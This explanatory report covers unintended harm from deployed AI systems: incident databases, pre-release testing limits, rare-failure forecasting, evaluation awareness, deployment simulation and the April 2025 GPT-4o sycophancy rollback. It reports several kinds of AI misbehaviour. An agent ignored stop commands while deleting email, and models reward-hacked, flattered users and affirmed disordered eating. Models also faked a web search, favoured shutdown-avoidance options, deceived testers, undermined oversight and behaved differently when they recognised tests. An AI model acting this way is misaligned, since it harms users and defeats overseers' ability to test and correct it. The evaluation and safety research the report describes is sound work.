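# Preventing unintended harm from AI systems already in use: testing, release, monitoring and incident reporting

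## What goes wrong with AI systems in use, and how often?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use sometimes cause unintended harm. In February 2026, for example, an AI program reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails and continued despite commands to stop. Yue directs work at Meta on AI alignment, which aims to keep AI systems to the goals people set for them. The program ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a person's own accounts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists this case with 147 others that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, added between May and July 2026. The others include a law firm's emergency court motion containing AI-generated errors and a moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users of the chat service Discord over harmless images.

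### Terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An AI system is the model together with the software, instructions, tools and permissions around it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or filling in web forms, over many steps with little supervision. An unintended consequence is harm that neither the developer nor the user meant to cause. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, for instance by cloning a daughter's voice to fake her kidnapping.

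For the events themselves, the most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

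- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance of the same kind that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. The OpenClaw case is therefore an incident if Yue lost mail she needed, and a near miss if she stopped the program in time. Laws that require companies to report incidents differ in which events they count.

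The OECD's wording does not distinguish accidents from malice. Perset and Aranda state that "use" includes intentional misuse, so a fraudster's deepfake and a chatbot's bad medical advice are both incidents. That is reasonable for a body that wants to track all harm, but it means that OECD totals do not measure unintended harm alone.

### Four causes of unintended harm

Training adjusts a model until it scores well on a measure that is only a stand-in for what people want. The same mismatch arises wherever someone chooses a target for software to optimise. When Starbucks deployed an algorithm that fitted staff shifts to predicted store traffic, workers' hours changed constantly, often at short notice. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) attributes this to a design that put the company's cost savings first and left out workers' need for predictable schedules and pay.

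Two versions of this problem are reward hacking and sycophancy. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding agent scored on passing tests can raise its score by rewriting the tests. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It can arise because developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. One case in Atherton's list is an allegation that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025.

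Measurements of sycophancy are harder to find than anecdotes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes a benchmark called INTIMA, which put 368 prompts about companionship to four models. The models' responses deepened the user's attachment more often than they kept a boundary. The attachment category includes agreeing with users when the model should not, but also posing as human and drawing users away from other relationships, so the result does not measure sycophancy alone. Newer models have since replaced all four.

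AI systems can also fail when the conditions of use differ from those of training and testing, which researchers call distributional shift. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a nearby creek or channel. The database entry does not establish what the car's training covered, but flooded streets are the sort of condition that can be rare in training and still occur in use.

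Excess access contributes to harm in a different way, by letting an error do more damage rather than by producing the error. An agent with permission only to read Yue's mail and suggest deletions could have made the same mistake without deleting anything. The remedy is to give a system only the access its task requires, which engineers call least privilege.

The last cause is that people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Hoffmann describes how the testing organisation ETS ran voice-recognition software over recordings of an English test taken by immigrants to the United Kingdom, looking for people who had sat it for someone else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have alarmed anyone. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but the reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and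 the government cancelled thousands of visas.

Hoffmann infers that the reviewers were influenced by automation bias, the tendency to treat machine output as more objective than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer offered. Attentive users may also over-rely on a tool because they fear the consequences of overruling it. American doctors can in principle overrule NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. But many states require doctors to consult it, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the score, and some patients in chronic pain go without medication.

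### Where this way of thinking came from

The idea that such failures are ordinary engineering problems that can be studied by experiment owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Public discussion of AI accidents at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this led to needless speculation and proposed starting from the machine learning of the day. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. The paper lists five research problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

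- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owners cannot check every item.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but never with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
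- Robustness to distributional shift: habits learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking both come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is right but impractical to check often. In the remaining two problems, the objective is right but the learning process or the data causes trouble.

The paper's discussion of side effects shows why a list of prohibitions is not enough. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but an office holds too many other breakable things to list. The designer could instead penalise all change, measured as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present and initial states, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but this baseline is flawed when the robot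 is carrying a heavy box, because it would drop the box if it suddenly did nothing.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for getting into a position where it could easily do damage, such as bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They looked at measuring this with empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, but found it inadequate. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. Least privilege rests on similar reasoning, but can be applied with a list of permissions and without a formula for impact.

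The framing in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has held up well, with some gaps. The paper says that danger grows with autonomy and that systems which only output recommendations typically have limited potential to cause harm. That now looks too optimistic, because a person in distress may act on what a chatbot writes. The paper's five problems also concern the learner and its objective, whereas the main failure in the visa case was that reviewers deferred to the software. The paper predicted that its problems would become more important as AI improved, but people still dispute whether small failures predict large ones.

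### What the databases count

Most of the figures people quote come from two collections. One, the AI Incident Database, opened in November 2020. Its editors review submissions, many based on journalism, against a defined threshold of AI involvement. Stanford HAI's report gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, and notes that no year before 2022 reached 100. The report describes the database's records as reliable but slow to accumulate, and skewed toward English-language media and prominent cases. The database's editors also revise totals for past years, so publications can give different totals for the same year.

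Newer figures count cases by the date they were entered, and some of the events are years old. Atherton reports 108 cases added from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026. Judging by the case numbers, another 109 were added in the three months between, for a total of 365 in nine months, slightly more than the Stanford count for all of 2025. About fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated video around an election there and worked backward through the local press. Atherton warns against taking such clusters as a sign of how often harm occurs.

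Atherton sorts 27 of the 148 cases under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations and 12 under synthetic sexual abuse. Most of these 64 cases are deliberate misuse, so a surge in fraud alone could raise the total even if AI systems became no more prone to accidents.

The OECD runs the other collection, which is automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model screens the events tagged with AI concepts and discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar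 existing entries and merges duplicates.

Stanford HAI reports that the OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly count, and a six-month average of 326. The series needs careful handling because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and was still relabelling older entries afterwards. The OECD also does not verify the news reports. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and says that later coverage is likely to end up as a separate event. Its methodology page gives two daily rates for incidents and hazards together, around 10 in one place and 30 in another, without explaining the difference.

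Including hazards raises the count further. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Six of the nine entries then dated 2 December were hazards, including a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks, the Greek prime minister's remarks to students on deepfakes, and Elon Musk's view that AI could end humanity. None of these three is a near miss as an airline would use the term. The OECD fairly describes the tool as a monitor of "media discourse".

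### Why the counts cannot show whether AI is getting safer

The number of cases in a press-based database in a given year is roughly the product of three quantities:

cases recorded = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that the press and the database pick up

Only the number of recorded incidents is known. If use of AI systems doubled between 2024 and 2025 and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database would mean that harm per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only a quarter, harm per use rose by about 24%. Both assumptions fit the published totals, and neither database has the data on use needed to choose between them. The share of incidents recorded also varies, because it depends on what journalists find interesting and what an editor decides to research that quarter.

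The OECD reports on the front page of its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share also depends on how much other AI news is published, so more coverage of AI companies' results would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

A survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey comes closer to measuring how often incidents happen, because it covers a defined group of organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of them reported AI incidents. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. The survey leaves out China and relies on what organisations notice and admit. It also counts organisations rather than uses, so a firm that used AI ten times as much in 2025 as in 2024 still counts once in each year. This evidence is too limited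 to show whether things are getting better or worse.

Some harm is missing from all these figures. Hoffmann points out that the effects of AI companions on human relationships, or of over-reliance on AI on pupils' education, rarely occur as separate events. Harm from sycophancy is probably missing too, except for extreme cases that reach a court or a newspaper.

### What the cases show about prevention

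An incident collection can show how harm comes about even if it cannot give a rate. Hoffmann's study, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the AI Incident Database to derive six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases, then checks them against a random sample of 200. Three of the mechanisms involve someone who intends harm, and the other three do not.

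| Mechanism | What happens | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Bans on unacceptable uses; clear rules and independent oversight where society accepts the use, as in defence |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Controls on outputs and restricted access, often at some cost to legitimate use |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack alters what a system does or reveals | Redundancy, so that no important output depends on a single input |
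| AI failures | A system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | Testing and performance standards; a human review that people can appeal to |
| Failures of human oversight | People fail to notice or overrule bad output | Interfaces that suit human attention and reaction times; real freedom to overrule |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | An impact assessment before adoption, with the people it will affect |

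AI failures were the largest group, playing a part in 89 of the 200 sampled cases, and unintentional mechanisms outnumbered intentional ones. These proportions describe the database and reflect its bias toward striking stories. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design because outsiders could not see which model was involved.

A remedy for one mechanism of harm may do nothing for another. More accurate software would not have fixed the Starbucks schedules, which Hoffmann classes as integration harm because the tool did what the company wanted. It might not have helped in Chicago either, where police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that detects the sound of gunfire. Officers responded to about 70 of its alerts a day, which left them less time for other work, and they reached emergency callers more slowly. Human supervision does not always prevent harm either. Hoffmann cites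 findings that explanations of a system's output sometimes worsen people's biases, and that people who know more about AI can distrust good advice. In some of the crashes that American regulators investigated, the driver-assistance system handed control back less than a second before impact, too late for any driver to react.

Some failures will get through whatever developers do, so it matters who can find them afterwards. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Although people complained, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

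Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, citing a series of cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious damage. These cases show that weak systems can be dangerous, which is useful to know when a law applies only to the largest models. But showing that the correlation is weak would require figures on harm per use for both strong and weak systems, which the database does not have. The sample also predates the agent cases of 2026.

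Because the causes vary so much, prevention has to continue throughout a system's life. Developers test the system before release, then release it in stages so that a fault reaches few people at first. They monitor what happens when people use it in ways the tests did not cover, and they limit what an agent can access. When something still fails, they contain the damage, repair the fault and report the failure so that others can avoid it.

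## Why do tests before release miss failures?

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it and usually publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes the model, its risks and its safeguards. These tests catch many problems, but they involve far fewer prompts than real use, and those prompts differ from the ones people type. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

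### What developers test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, is a typical example. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It also tested how the model handles harmful requests, political questions and conversations about mental health. Other tests covered the model's work as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, and some of these involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page.

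Many tests before release are benchmark evaluations, in which the developer runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and has people or another model grade the answers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing versions, but they measure only what somebody thought to include. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users, although the update had looked good on the company's evaluations.

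In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests with fixed jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and with attacks that continue over several messages. Red-teaming can find failures that ordinary prompts would almost never trigger, so the share of attacks that succeed is a poor measure of how often ordinary users will encounter failures.

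Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of this work. A researcher supplies a starting instruction describing a situation to explore. An AI agent then holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test, using simulated users and tools, and the software scores and summarises the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimates that testing an idea about a model's behaviour takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on effort. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), 111 starting instructions drew deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse from a group of 14 models. These findings show that the behaviour can occur in some invented situations, but not how often it occurs in real use.

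Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026. There is some evidence that audits of this general kind work. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch.

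Developers also give outsiders early access. The GPT-6 Astra card includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators have less reason to want a good result, though they still depend on the developer for access.

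Readers cannot easily use system cards to work out which model is safest. Companies often test different things, and even when two report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*).

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer runs *n* test conversations and finds no failures. If the true probability of failure in each conversation is *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

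(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3 in 10,000. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model (a round number for illustration), that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, or zero. But to lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million test conversations without a failure, as many as all users have in three days.

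A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. In a system that handles 100 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about 1,000 times a day.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation relies on assumptions that real use breaks:

- The test conversations are independent. If a developer produces 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, and the template alone determines whether the model fails, the test contains only 100 separate trials. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times higher.
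- The test conversations come from the same mix as real ones. The bound says nothing about a type of conversation that the test left out.
- The grader notices every failure. If it notices only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.
- The system and its users stay the same. In practice, developers change a model's instructions and tools after release, and people find new uses for it.

The bound also applies only to the average, so it doesn't rule out frequent failures in a rare kind of conversation. For example, if conversations with people who are losing touch with reality make up a thousandth of the total, the model could fail in 30% of them and still have an overall failure rate of 3 in 10,000.

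### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how likely a harmful answer is. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in a test might still get a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

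They call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. One way to measure it is to put the same query to the model many times and count the failures. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers need to know how bad the worst query will be as the number of queries grows. They first convert each probability into a score:

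*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* reaches. A result in statistics called extreme value theory says that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution, for which the extreme scores lie on a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

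They estimate the constants *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert the score back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst query has a probability of 10⁻³. As *n* grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The formula implies that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should then fail about 0.6% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a million about 5%. The developer can therefore predict these failures even though every answer in the original test may have been safe.

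The same line also gives the chance of at least one failure across all queries. When each query gets one answer, this chance is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* produces a failure. Jones and colleagues found that the overall chance can be high even when no single query is particularly dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

Most of the experiments concerned misuse. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have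 been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a standard bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In an experiment closer to unintended harm, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a range of system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Even when no prompt in the test set had led the model to favour the bad option, they could forecast how often prompts would do so in a larger set, with an average error of about a factor of 11. The bell-curve method was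 wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. However, the option a model picks in a quiz may not match what it does as an agent.

The method improves on counting failures, but relying on it alone would be risky. The forecasts depend on just ten data points. The researchers checked them on sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but 100 million conversations a day is 100,000 times more than a test of 1,000 queries. They also drew the test and the larger set from the same source, and the assumption that the two match is the one most likely to fail in real use. The method also requires someone to have already specified the behaviour to look for.

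Cost is a further problem. In most experiments, the researchers saved money by calculating the probability of one exact answer, although a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. When they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, their predictions of whether the worst probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

### How test conditions differ from real use

Developers often choose test prompts because they are hard. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking says that its content tests were built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Hard prompts are useful for finding weaknesses but poor at predicting how often failures will occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well such prompts predicted whether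 a type of bad output would become more or less common in a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the right direction in seven, about what chance would produce.

Some tests measure the wrong activity. OpenAI published results from conversational tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, but said it did not believe the results reflected the model's real-world risk.

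Long conversations are harder to test than single questions. A model that fails in one reply out of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in 100 replies, even if the length of the conversation doesn't affect the failure rate. It probably does, because each reply depends on everything before it, including the model's own mistakes. Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 differed between the two kinds of test. On single messages, the model gave harmless answers slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Over several turns, it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer with only the single-message results might have focused on illegal substances and missed the decline in these two areas.

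Agents are harder to test because their behaviour depends on the files, websites and programs around them. A single coding task can involve hundreds of actions, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A test environment may contain no such failures. The tested agent may also differ from the one that customers use. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. This made the test stricter, but it did not measure how well the complete system performs.

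In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues describe systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking standardisation. They consider pre-deployment evaluations inadequate for problems that may appear only in real use, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises the report's broader concern as an "evaluation gap" between assessment before release and real-world usefulness or risk. The causes include narrow tests, differences between test and real conditions, and data contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data.

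A model may do worse in use than its test scores suggest, or it may be able to do something dangerous that it almost never does unprompted. A test of ability therefore cannot replace a test of how the model tends to behave.

### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, even a large and varied test can give misleading results.

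Williams and colleagues used several methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. One monitor looked for explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and another looked for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

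| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The metagaming rates are more worrying than the figures near 100% because they come from the model's own unprompted reasoning during the task. The high figures come from asking the copy a direct question, and it relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style wording, so they don't show that the model noticed the test while taking it.

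Measurements of evaluation awareness in later models are mixed, but most show an increase. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many without writing it down. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always state it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

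The most recent results come from Google and OpenAI. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that evaluation awareness is much higher in Google's model of that name, although its effect on the results is unclear. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two companies use different tests and definitions, so their figures do not show whose models have more evaluation awareness.

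There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced tests of alignment. In a LessWrong post, Ivanov relays that Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

A model that recognises a test can behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly due to what the models think the test is measuring. The models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its rates were wrong for real use.

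### Replaying real conversations

The most promising remedy is to test the new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
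4. Use automatic graders to count how many replies show each known kind of misbehaviour. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

To protect privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and its software removed account details and identifying information before the analysis. The main study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software.

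Replaying conversations largely removes the clues that they are tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones to be tests. Forecasts based on replay were also reasonably accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Replay predicted the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for difficult prompts.

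Replay looks less impressive when compared with simply assuming that a new model's failure rates will match the old model's, which takes no extra work. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this guess in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. Williams and colleagues say this is because many of the rates had hardly changed. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay was closer in 8. Those categories matter most, but a developer does not know in advance which they will be. The GPT-5.4 trial was also imperfect because, although the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates, they used an improvement to the method that they had made after the model's release.

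The researchers' biggest success and biggest error both involved "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Nobody had listed this as a type of misbehaviour, but the researchers found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. However, when they forecast its rate in GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

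To find out why some forecasts were so far off, researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations in simulation. The failure rates should have matched those in the original conversations, so any difference had to come from the simulation itself. These differences were the main source of the large errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

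Realism is harder to achieve for agents, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI has since used the method in release testing, and its GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on internal coding sessions.

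Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for an independent auditor to do a rough check, at least of chatbots. These results come from OpenAI's study of its own models, and other companies' models might be harder to predict.

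Replaying old conversations still misses several kinds of failure. It tests only one reply, so it cannot show how a user and a model might influence each other for the worse over the following hour. Old conversations also lack the requests people will make once a model has new abilities. The graders for deception depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. Even a few false alarms can distort the count of a rare behaviour.

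Sample size also remains a limit on what tests can find. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur about 500 times in a day of 100 million messages. For rarer failures, the company still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about ten times a day in a system handling 100 million conversations daily.

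## How can a bad release be stopped, limited or undone?

Because tests before release miss some failures, a developer also needs ways to hold back a version it has doubts about, limit how many people it reaches, and roll it back if it does harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days and published two unusually detailed accounts of what happened.

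### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company builds these updates. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model. Late in training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

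The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weights can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

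OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the new model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

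The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already had research under way on emotional reliance. Some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem in their hands-on testing. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these impressions but released it because the A/B test users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision.

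The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday 25 April: the update reached all users.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

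OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg account of an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy, an early trial for volunteers, and fuller announcements of small updates.

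OpenAI seems to have kept part of this promise. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety card for an incremental update that October, includes simulated conversations about mental health and tests of whether the models deceive users.

### Sycophancy in newer models

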